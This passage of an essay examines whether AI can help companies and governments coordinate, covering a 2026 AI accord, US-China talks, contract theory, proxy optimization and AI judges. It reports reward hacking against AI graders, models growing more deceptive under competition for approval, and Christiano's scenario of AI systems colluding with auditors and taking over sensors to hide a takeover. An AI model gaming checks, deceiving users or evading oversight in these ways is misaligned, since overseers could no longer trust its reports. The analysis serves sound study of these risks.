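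The accord now has some deadlines. After officials met with the companies on December 3, the White House said that each company had agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These are the first dates by which an outsider could say that a signatory had failed to do something, though the White House announced no penalty. The first standards are due four months after the signing of a simple voluntary accord, in an industry whose employees think it may be close to automating its own research.

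The two governments that Shulman's argument depends on have also been talking. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a September summit to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Their officials discussed an emergency mechanism for each country to notify the other of serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two sides were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. They also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced AI.

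Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made by AI. He also said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

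If both governments keep to this understanding, it could prevent the kind of automated war that Shulman and his critic argued about. However, neither government has described a way to check compliance, and a general who approves whatever the machine recommends would satisfy the wording. The understanding also does not restrict the larger race. Bessent called the race and the military agreement two very different matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). At the same time, the United States was tightening its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said that the two countries would work on "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins".

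None of these reports describes AI helping to reach or police an agreement. The auditors under the accord may use AI in their tests, but the accord's four kinds of control don't depend on AI. People wrote the statements, and officials negotiated in person. Nobody is known to have asked aligned AI to design cooperation, so the events of 2026 provide little evidence about Kosoy's idea that it could.

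Shulman was right that the number of parties is small enough for them to talk. Two presidents met twice in two months, and six company leaders signed one document. He also predicted that leaders would act if an AI they trusted told them they were about to die. No such warning is on record, so the lack of a slowdown doesn't refute him. Leaders did receive warnings from people, including the chief scientists of companies that would profit from ignoring the danger, but those warnings led to audits and talks instead of a slower pace.

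An AI adviser might be more convincing, especially if the Chinese leaders' own AI independently gave them the same forecast. But accuracy alone may not be enough. Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A leader who believes the winner takes everything could accept a 10 percent risk of disaster and still want to go faster, if he thought losing was worse. A faithful AI would have to tell him whether he was right, and then help him with whatever he decided.

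The timing problem is harder to answer. Shulman describes superintelligent advisers that leaders have good reason to trust. But developers have to get through the present race before anyone has such an adviser, and the pressure to hurry makes the first one less likely to deserve that trust. In 2021 Shulman himself said that the more important coordination problems would arise in this earlier period, when people would have to solve them with whatever tools they had.

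## What agreements can protect when value is poorly measured

In his exchange with Christiano, Critch predicted that automated companies would often bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as maximizing production, and fail over complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. If he is right, making bargaining easier could speed up the companies' drift away from what people want, because AI delegates would make many more deals over simple objectives.

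Delegates for two companies could settle the price, grade and delivery date of 1,000 tonnes of steel in seconds. If the buyer complained, an arbitrator could weigh the steel and test it. But if the companies promised to keep the town around the steelworks a good place to live, the arbitrator would not know what to measure to decide whether they had kept the promise.

### What an outsider can check

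Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people write and enforce agreements, gives a reason to expect this pattern. A court, or an AI adjudicator that holds deposits, can punish a broken promise only if it can establish that somebody broke it. Economists call a fact verifiable if an outside enforcer can establish it at reasonable cost. They call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what a party should do in some situations.

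*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't mean to promise delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because thinking and drafting take time, and because extra terms make disputes more expensive. Sometimes one party notices a gap but keeps quiet because mentioning it would reveal something the other side could use. Some terms are missing because no enforcer could verify them.

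AI could close many of these gaps. An AI delegate could draft terms for a thousand unlikely events, and a confidential AI auditor could read records that a company would never show a court. But some facts are unverifiable because nobody has managed to define them, rather than because somebody is hiding them. An auditor with full access can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it can't determine whether the company is good for the town unless someone can explain what to look for.

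Contracts with gaps still work every day. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom fill the gap, because she expects that breaking the vase would mean paying for the damage, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

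Companies that deal with each other for years can also act on things they both see but couldn't prove to a judge. Each can stop cooperating when it thinks the other has behaved badly. This lets agreements cover some poorly measured things, such as good faith. It is harder among hundreds of companies, or between governments with few shared customs, where an honest difference of opinion can look like a betrayal. An AI arbitrator might apply a vague standard such as "reasonable care", but the early evidence is discouraging. Even in the simple board game that Wyse and colleagues used, contracts that a language model had to interpret did worse than no contracts at all.

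Two careless rivals can avoid this problem by merging. The new owner keeps whatever both plants earn, so neither has to verify the other's care. In the two-firm game, the merged company earns 6 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners, so it has reason to be careful even without a treaty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a more general result, that ownership should go to whoever makes the most important decisions that no contract can cover. But the merged company has a monopoly, and its earnings are still only a proxy for what its products do for people.

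### Rewarding one task among several

An agreement that covers only the verifiable part of a job can be worse than no agreement. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the tests and stop teaching what the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear speech.

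In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks. Her employer sees only imperfect measures of the results, and pays her a fixed sum plus a bonus based on each measure. Measurement errors make her income uncertain, so the employer must compensate her for the risk. With one measure, this compensation is ½*ra*²*v*, where *a* is the bonus per unit, *v* is the variance of the measurement error, and *r* is how strongly she dislikes risk. When a task is almost impossible to measure, *v* is very large, and the employer does best to offer almost no bonus for it.

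Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the burden on a worker depends on her total effort, not on how she divides it among tasks. Without bonuses, she then has no reason to neglect any task. Even a tiny bonus for one task makes an hour spent on it worth more to her than an hour spent on anything else, so she moves her effort there. The employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even if he can measure one task accurately. A fixed wage works only if she is willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

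An employer who can't reward a task directly can still encourage it by making the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that firms should restrict employees' outside activities most where their main work is hardest to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run errands during working hours, because she earns less when she isn't selling. A clerk on a fixed salary earns the same either way, so his employer needs a rule against errands.

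Rivals can use the same idea. If they can't write an enforceable contract about quality, they can try to limit activities that draw effort away from it, such as advertising. This is the best theoretical case for agreements that cover only what can be counted, but whether such agreements work depends on what competitors do with the effort they save.

### Where the freed effort goes

Suppose each firm in an industry has 10 units of effort. The value of its work to people is the square root of its effort on a measured task plus the square root of its effort on an unmeasured one, so the first few units on either task do the most good. Customers can see only the measured task, and competition pushes all 10 units into it. The firms then agree to spend no more than 5 units each on it.

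| | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Worthless activity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Cap, and the rest goes to the unmeasured task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Cap, and the rest goes to something worthless | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.24 |

The firms comply fully in both of the capped cases, and an inspector who checks only the measured task can't tell the two cases apart. The outcome depends on what wins customers besides the measured task. If nothing else does, a firm loses no business by putting its spare effort into the unmeasured task, and staff who care about that task will be glad to do it. If celebrity endorsements win customers, a firm that spends its 5 units on quality loses business to one that spends them on endorsements. Firms then compete on endorsements instead, and people are worse off than before the agreement. This shift of competition from what an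 agreement limits to what it doesn't limit is called displacement.

A cap can help people even if the firms waste most of the effort it frees. If each firm puts 0.86 of its 5 spare units into the unmeasured task and wastes the rest, people are as well off as before, because the first effort put into the neglected task yields so much. A looser cap is safer. A cap of 9 leaves people 0.16 worse off if the firm wastes the spare unit and 0.84 better off if it doesn't, while a cap of 5 could leave them 0.93 worse off or 1.31 better off. This favours starting with a loose cap and tightening it once people have seen where the effort goes.

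### Cruisers and piano bars

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of these ships, and Japan 315,000. The treaty also limited most other warships to 10,000 tons each and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a navy could build.

The three largest navies started no new battleships until 1937, apart from two that the treaty allowed Britain. They built cruisers instead, many of them as close as possible to 10,000 tons and armed with 8-inch guns. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this. The London treaty of 1930 capped these heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. But it counted a cruiser as heavy only if it had guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan designed cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and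 the United States responded with cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

The treaties probably saved a great deal of money, even though competition shifted from battleships to heavy cruisers. The three navies' combined allowance for heavy cruisers was about 435,000 tons, less than the American battleship allowance alone. But battleship tonnage was becoming an outdated measure of naval power. Navies turned some of their unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war.

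In a peacetime case, US federal regulators controlled fares on flights between states for forty years, until 1978. Airlines couldn't undercut one another, so they competed by adding flights, meals and lounges. In the early 1970s American Airlines put piano bars in some of its jumbo jets. With so many flights, airlines filled slightly less than half of their seats in 1971, compared with more than 70 percent in 2000, two decades after Congress deregulated fares.

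Frequent flights were convenient for passengers, but this competition was probably worth less to them than it cost. Federal fare controls did not cover flights within California, where travellers could fly between San Francisco and Los Angeles for about half the fare of an interstate trip of the same length. The regulators eventually tried to limit flights as well, by letting three large airlines agree to cut their schedules on some long routes.

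A limit on the chips developers may use to train AI would encourage similar moves. Developers could look for more efficient training methods, buy better data, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Some of these might be safer than training a larger model, but no one could tell which by counting chips.

### What happens to whatever a measure omits

A cap may send effort somewhere useless, but an agreement to maximize a poor measure can destroy what the measure omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another. These people give an AI a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the AI improves the proxy as far as it can.

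One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. In a simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy kept rising. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

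How much this matters depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Total value is *x* + *y*, neither good can go below zero, and resources limit the world to states where 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> is at most 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to zero. The total is then also 4.25, which is worse for people who started with 3 of each (a total of 6) but slightly better for those who started with 2 of each (a total of 4).

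If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would end at 4.32 and the total would be −5.68. Losing ten units of beauty would have raised happiness by only 0.07. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases like this. It shows that optimizing an incomplete proxy will push total value below any chosen level if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the world must not be able to change without limit while remaining both feasible and good. Mathematically, the feasible states with at least a given value must form a compact set.

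Neth objects that the compactness condition excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His simpler test is whether the proxy omits something that people now have more than the minimum of, and whose loss would leave them worse off than they are today, whatever they gained in exchange. If so, optimizing the proxy will eventually make things worse. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers would eventually be worse off if no quantity of trivial papers could make up for the loss of significant ones. The result covers only the long run, so it can't be used to predict when the losses will begin.

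Adding the missing attributes to the proxy is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that cares about everything people care about but may weigh the attributes differently. For example, an AI managing a restaurant might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that wrong weights can lead to any outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, including whichever of these outcomes people like least. It does not show that training is likely to produce such weights. Still, parties pursuing a goal together would have to agree on how to weigh its parts as well as on what the parts are.

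### Counting, trading and pursuing a shared goal

These results suggest ranking agreements by how much the parties have to be able to measure.

| Agreement | What the parties have to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting an input | A number that an inspector can check | Tons of battleships, or chips used for training |
| Trading | What each party would accept, honestly reported | A delivery company pays residents to use their street |
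| Pursuing an outcome together | Whether the outcome is improving, by a measure that stays accurate under pressure | Safe AI, or a well-informed public |

Limits on inputs require the least agreement about value. The five naval powers needed only a definition of a battleship and a way to weigh one, even though they did not share a view of what made a navy good or a peace fair.

A trade doesn't require a shared measure of value either, since each side can judge the deal by its own standards. But each side has to know its own interests and report them reasonably honestly. Honesty is already hard to get, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows, and knowing one's interests may get harder as AI becomes more persuasive. In Christiano's scenario, companies profit mostly by manipulating consumers, so what people agree to buy is a poor proxy for what is good for them. A limit on the number of chips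 in a data centre is less exposed to this problem, because persuasion can lead people to accept a bad trade but can't change how many chips there are.

People who pursue an outcome together need aligned measurement, meaning a measure that keeps tracking what they value even when strong optimizers are rewarded for raising it. Without that, better coordination can do harm. In Neth's example, people start with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty. If they can't agree on anything, they keep all 6 units. If they agree to maximize measured happiness and carry out the plan efficiently, their total falls to 4.25, because they lose beauty they would otherwise have kept.

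Parties can sometimes pursue an outcome by counting inputs, if somebody understands how the inputs affect it. Scientists had linked certain chemicals to ozone loss, so the members of the Montreal Protocol could limit tonnes of those chemicals instead of promising to restore the ozone layer. Scientists also measured the ozone layer, but no company's income depended on their readings, so companies had little reason to distort them. The agreement still led to a different harm, because manufacturers switched to substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members agreed to limit those too, which they could do because climate scientists had a good measure of the new harm.

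### How far input limits relieve the pressure on proxies

When an economy optimizes poor proxies for value, agreements that depend on measuring value well are difficult. Agreements could instead limit the resources that companies spend on raising their proxies, since those resources can still be counted. It is unclear how much good such limits would do.

Two news sites that compete for clicks might each test possible headlines on a sample of readers before publishing a story, then keep the one that attracts the most. If one possible headline in a thousand is a clever deception that beats every honest one, a site that tests 20 headlines has a 2 percent chance of finding such a deception, and a site that tests 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. If both sites agree to test no more than 20 per story, they can keep about the same share of readers and will deceive them far less often. An inspector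 can check that they comply by counting tests, without having to define or detect deception.

This works because a proxy does most of its damage when someone searches hard for ways to raise it. The limit also doesn't need to be exact. If Neth's society starts with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, the optimizer at first raises the total from 6 to 6.64. The total is back at 6 when happiness reaches 4, and then falls to 4.25. Stopping at any point before happiness reaches 4 leaves people better off than they started, so they need only a rough idea of when to stop and don't have to measure beauty precisely.

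Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard the AI itself optimizes. One design, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the best few percent of options instead of always taking the best. If 5,000 headlines included five deceptive ones, all ranked in the top 50, a quantilizer that chose from those 50 would pick a deceptive one 10 percent of the time. But a site that used one would lose readers to a site that always took the top headline. So in a race, even this safeguard needs an agreement, and checking how a rival's software makes its choices is harder than counting its tests.

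Slower optimization also gives people time to correct their proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an AI can keep making things better if people regularly update its proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Their guarantee requires the AI to waste nothing and to change the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. Competitors are unlikely to go that slowly without a limit that binds them all. People also have to notice which neglected attribute has become important, and a limit on inputs doesn't help with that.

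A fixed limit becomes less effective as companies learn to get more out of whatever it restricts. The news sites could use AI to predict readers' reactions and test only the most promising headlines. If this raised the share of deceptions among the tested headlines from one in a thousand to one in ten, a site running 20 tests would find at least one deception 88 percent of the time, and both sites would still be within the limit. Similarly, if better software doubled what developers could do with a chip each year, a fixed cap on chips would let them do eight times as much after three years. Tightening the cap at the right rate would require estimating what the chips can now do, which is again a measurement problem.

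Someone also has to decide what to limit. A cap of 20 tests might improve headlines, but it would do great harm in medical research, where extra tests find better drugs. A cartel's restriction on output is also an input limit from the customers' point of view, and it is just as easy to count. So the parties need some understanding of which activities do harm, and people outside the agreement need a way to object.

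Competitors can agree on what to contribute as well as what to hold back. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do best when they put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weaker ones. In the example with 10 units of effort, each firm could hand 2 units to an independent body that did only the unmeasured task. The value would then be 4.24, close to the best possible. Inspectors could easily check that the firms had contributed. AI companies could fund safety research this way, with researchers on fixed salaries. But the arrangement depends on finding people who will do the work well without a bonus, and it would fail if the body began to judge them by how many reports they published.

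The same dependence on people's own motives limits every agreement of this type. A cap removes some of the pressure to chase a proxy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue something better. It helps most when competition stops people from doing better than they already want to, as with Alexander's coffee growers who would rather not spray. An owner who wants only profit will keep the savings or look for another way to win customers. As AI takes over more of the work in a proxy-optimizing economy, fewer of the growers, editors and engineers who would use the freedom a cap gives them well will still be working. An AI that does what its owner wants will use that freedom well only if the owner asks for something other than a higher proxy score.

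## Whether AI can supply the missing measurement

Suppose the owner of a steelworks does ask for something better than a higher proxy score, and tells her AI delegate to keep the town around the works a good place to live. The delegate then has to recognize a good result. So does any monitor that checks whether her competitors are keeping a similar promise. A sceptic can argue that a proxy-optimizing economy will not produce such tools:

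1. To pursue an outcome together, competitors need delegates and monitors whose judgments track what people value.
2. Developers train these tools, and customers choose among them, by proxies such as ratings, sales and test scores.
3. A tool that comes out of this process serves the proxy wherever the proxy and the value differ.
4. Coordination that relies on such tools therefore repeats the fault it should cure.

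If this is right, competitors can't coordinate without good measures, and can't get good measures without coordinating.

Taken strictly, the argument would also apply to hospitals, which hire doctors on proxies such as exam results and references, yet most doctors still try to cure their patients. Premise 3 is plausible only where training or competition searches hard enough to find cases where the proxy and the value diverge. The argument also doesn't apply to agreements that can be checked by counting alone, such as a cap on chips. But machine learning does search hard, and checking a promise about the town takes more than counting.

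Three proposals are meant to make premise 2 false by giving developers something better than a proxy to aim at: delegates that learn from the people they serve, AI judges of qualities that are hard to count, and richer models of what people value. Krier disputes premise 3 because he expects customers to abandon agents that don't serve them. A more modest reply is that the tools may only have to track value well enough for the next agreement, which weakens premise 1.

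### How well a delegate can know its principal

The most encouraging result is from 2024, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched 69 percent of the person's answers. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched 81 percent of their own answers, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as they were.

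In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a tougher test. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to many earlier questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes the average correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people. The detailed personal data helped the twins rank people relative to one another but did little to help them predict anyone's exact answer. The twins were also more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. If delegates have the same bias, they will bargain best for people who already do well.

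Newer models probably predict better, and a delegate that had worked for someone for years would have more information about them than any survey could provide. Its estimates also don't need to be perfect. Suppose a delegate evaluates 100 possible deals. Their true values to its principal follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $100, and the delegate's estimates contain random errors of the same size. On average, the deal it rates highest will look worth about $355 but actually be worth about $177. With perfect estimates, it would find one worth $251 on average. Random errors therefore reduce the principal's gains from bargaining but leave most of them intact.

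A delegate's errors are more dangerous when the other side can find them. A seller's agent that can practise on a copy of the buyer's delegate will look for offers the delegate overrates, and the delegate may then accept a deal that leaves the buyer worse off than no deal.

Accurate prediction can also be the wrong target. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models did. It learned to reproduce people's choices, including their mistakes. A delegate trained this way might correctly predict that its principal will watch videos until two in the morning and plan her evenings around that, even if she considers the habit a mistake.

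*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to preferences in general. A person who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and her choices look the same either way. Economists have tried to fix this problem, for example by ignoring choices people make while addicted. But someone then has to decide what counts as addiction, and the record of choices can't settle that. Asking her directly doesn't fully solve the problem either, because after a long conversation with an AI system it can be hard to tell which wishes were hers and which were suggestions she accepted.

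Other people's AI systems may also change what she wants. In a 2021 exchange, Christiano argued that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so an equally capable assistant could warn her. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, doubted this would work for moral and philosophical arguments, where neither she nor her assistant could recognize the error. Christiano's defence also requires an assistant as capable as the attacker's, and she may not be able to afford one.

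Krier acknowledges that designing an agent aligned with its user, and producing evidence that it is, is "the hardest part". He says people want a negotiating agent to reflect their tactics, their ethical limits and the reputation they hope to have, so the agent has to learn more than a list of prices. He doesn't think anyone will solve this permanently, and expects people to get by with imperfect solutions.

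### AI judges under pressure

An AI judge is a language model that grades work against a written standard. It could process the steelworks' records and a thousand residents' comments, then score how well the company treats the town. Such grades can be quite good when nobody is trying to please the judge. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choice of the better of two chatbot answers matched people's choices more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

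Grades become much less reliable once somebody optimizes for them. In 2025, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues presented a program that gives the same irrelevant reply to every question, worded to confuse the AI judge of a popular chatbot benchmark. After the benchmark's adjustment for reply length, the program beat a version of GPT-4 in 86.5 percent of comparisons.

A model can come to exploit such a flaw during training without anyone looking for it. Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:", because the judge marked them as correct. A single colon fooled some judges. The researchers then trained a new judge on examples of empty answers, and it was much harder to fool in this way, but this kind of repair requires someone to notice the flaw first.

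An earlier experiment shows how much pressure a judge can bear. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let one large AI judge stand in for people's true opinions and trained other judges to imitate it. They then selected the answers that the imitations liked best. True quality first rose and then fell, roughly according to the formula

quality gained = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *d* measures the strength of selection, α the initial benefit from following the judge, and β how quickly the judge's flaws reduce that benefit as selection gets stronger. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives a *d* of 2, and choosing the best of about 24 million gives a *d* of 4. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and falls to 0 when *d* is 4. A better judge that halved β would move the peak to *d* = 4 and double the peak gain to 2. Larger judges held up better in the experiment.

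An imperfect judge is therefore useful if people know when to stop relying on it. Gao and his colleagues could see true quality fall because they had the large judge for comparison. The steel town has no such standard, and the imitation's score wouldn't reveal the decline because it keeps rising as true quality falls.

### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues think the problem starts with how institutions record what people want. Suppose someone joins a social network for meaningful connection with friends. The recommendation software records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Each successive record contains less of what the person wanted.

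In their view, written principles don't solve the problem. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, a developer's instruction to be helpful doesn't determine whether the system should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers. People asked for their values also tend to offer slogans such as "family values," which may express a view about child welfare or just loyalty to a political side.

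They propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. They compare this to grammar, which constrains sentences but leaves people free to choose what to say. A model might exclude things, such as wealth, that people want only as a means to something else. Under such a model, a change in someone's values might also count as an improvement only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one.

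Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues have tried a version of this. They asked people how ChatGPT should answer difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they would consider when choosing a reply. One person might begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, after reflection, care about whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph" and used it to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen.

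Edelman and colleagues propose markets based on measurements of this kind. An AI intermediary would represent thousands of customers and pay companies according to how much they helped those customers flourish, as judged by the customers' own values. A gym would be paid for its members' lasting vitality instead of collecting fees from them, and an AI assistant company would earn more when its users' lives went well. The intermediary would also give scattered customers some bargaining power.

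The 89 percent is a good sign that people can accept the method, but nobody's income depended on the answers. A gym paid for its members' vitality could recruit people who are already vigorous, or coach members on what to tell the interviewer. The interviewer is itself a language model, so premise 2 applies to it too. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions, and describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. If it works, it will give developers a better target than clicks. Aligned measurement requires that the target stay accurate when companies compete to hit it, and nobody has tested whether it does.

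### Does competition reward loyal delegates?

Krier calls competition "the primary force" that will make agents loyal to their users, as long as users can switch agents very easily. He also argues that no company will want an agent that exploits loopholes in its instructions.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how competition for approval changes a language model. El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played 20 people, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the messages that most of this audience preferred.

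The table gives the results for the version of the training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers used a separate AI system to detect harmful content and checked that system against human ratings.

| Task and harm | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Harmful messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
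| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more deceptive in five of these six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

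Most kinds of harmful message were still rare. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more contests, so competition doesn't always reward deception. The models are far weaker than current ones, and the audiences were simulated. In the one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which suggests that the simulated audience was a fair guide to what sells.

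Krier could reply that these models were loyal, since they worked for the seller and deceived people on the other side of the deal. But companies also have to sell delegates, and a user who picks the one that sounds best is in the same position as El and Zou's audience, except that she will live with the results and can switch. Krier counts on that experience, which the experiment left out.

How much a user can learn from experience depends on how often she makes similar deals. Suppose one delegate gets her 5 percent less than another, and the value of individual deals varies by about 30 percent for other reasons. She would need about 290 deals with each delegate before the difference stood out clearly from chance. She could reach that number buying groceries, but not houses. A consumer group that pooled records from thousands of users could find the difference in a day, if it could get the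 records and judge what each deal was worth. Competition is thus most likely to reward loyal delegates when purchases are frequent and their results are easy to see, and least likely when decisions are rare and their effects take years to appear.

In his exchange with Critch, Christiano also raised the possibility that, for many uses, customers will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seems to do a good job, pleases the board and passes the best audits people can understand. Companies would then have little commercial reason to make it safer.

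### A world that passes every audit

Christiano developed this idea in a second story, published in 2021, soon after Critch's. It begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, design robots and choose investments. People soon can't follow why the systems act as they do, so they judge them by results: whether the products sell, the accounts grow and the cities stay safe in war games.

At first there are embarrassing failures. A financial adviser puts its client's money in a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a profit it never made. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine. People respond sensibly by penalizing an AI system if anyone later discovers a fraud, auditing the auditors, and adding more cameras and satellites, after which the failures stop.

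Each repair trains the systems to avoid whatever people would eventually notice and dislike. That is nearly the same as doing what people want, as long as people can find out what happened. For example, if a penalty applies only to what people discover within a year, a fraud that takes two years to surface is still profitable.

Regulation works too, as far as anyone can see. When drones begin to threaten cities, new rules make each attack traceable to somebody who has to pay for the damage. Countries sign treaties against the worst abuses. Nobody understands how the rules and treaties operate, but people know they work because nobody is dying. Governments could still shut everything down, but they forecast that any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

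For a while, people learn about the dangers from watchdog systems, and some of the warnings lead to real improvements. Eventually people can't tell true warnings from false ones. An auditor trained to reassure them finds no problem, and one trained to be suspicious always finds a problem that it can't explain. In the end, machines take over the sensors and the data centres and feed them good news for ever, even though people are dead or powerless.

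This world has all the treaties, monitors, liability rules and competent institutions that advocates of AI-assisted coordination ask for, but they all depend on measurements that no longer match reality. One reader compared it to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks traded products that even their own analysts didn't fully understand.

Christiano didn't present the story as his forecast. It makes alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, and he thought people would probably have more time to solve the problem. When another reader asked why no AI system would gain by exposing the takeover, he answered that people would train systems to do so if they could understand the evidence. The plan succeeds only because it doesn't look bad to people even after somebody points out every catch. So the story depends on a large gap between what AI systems can do and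 what they can explain, and nobody knows whether there will be one.

He attributed the disaster to the individual machines, each of which acted to make things look good. Better agreements among them would have changed nothing, because the outcome would have met all of their goals.

### Good enough for the next agreement

The best answer to the circularity argument is that people have solved such problems before. Showing that mercury expands evenly as it warms requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists started with the bodily sense of hot and cold, built crude instruments that mostly agreed with it, and used those to make better instruments that could correct it. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with one another. He trusted air thermometers because they agreed,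 while mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed at high temperatures.

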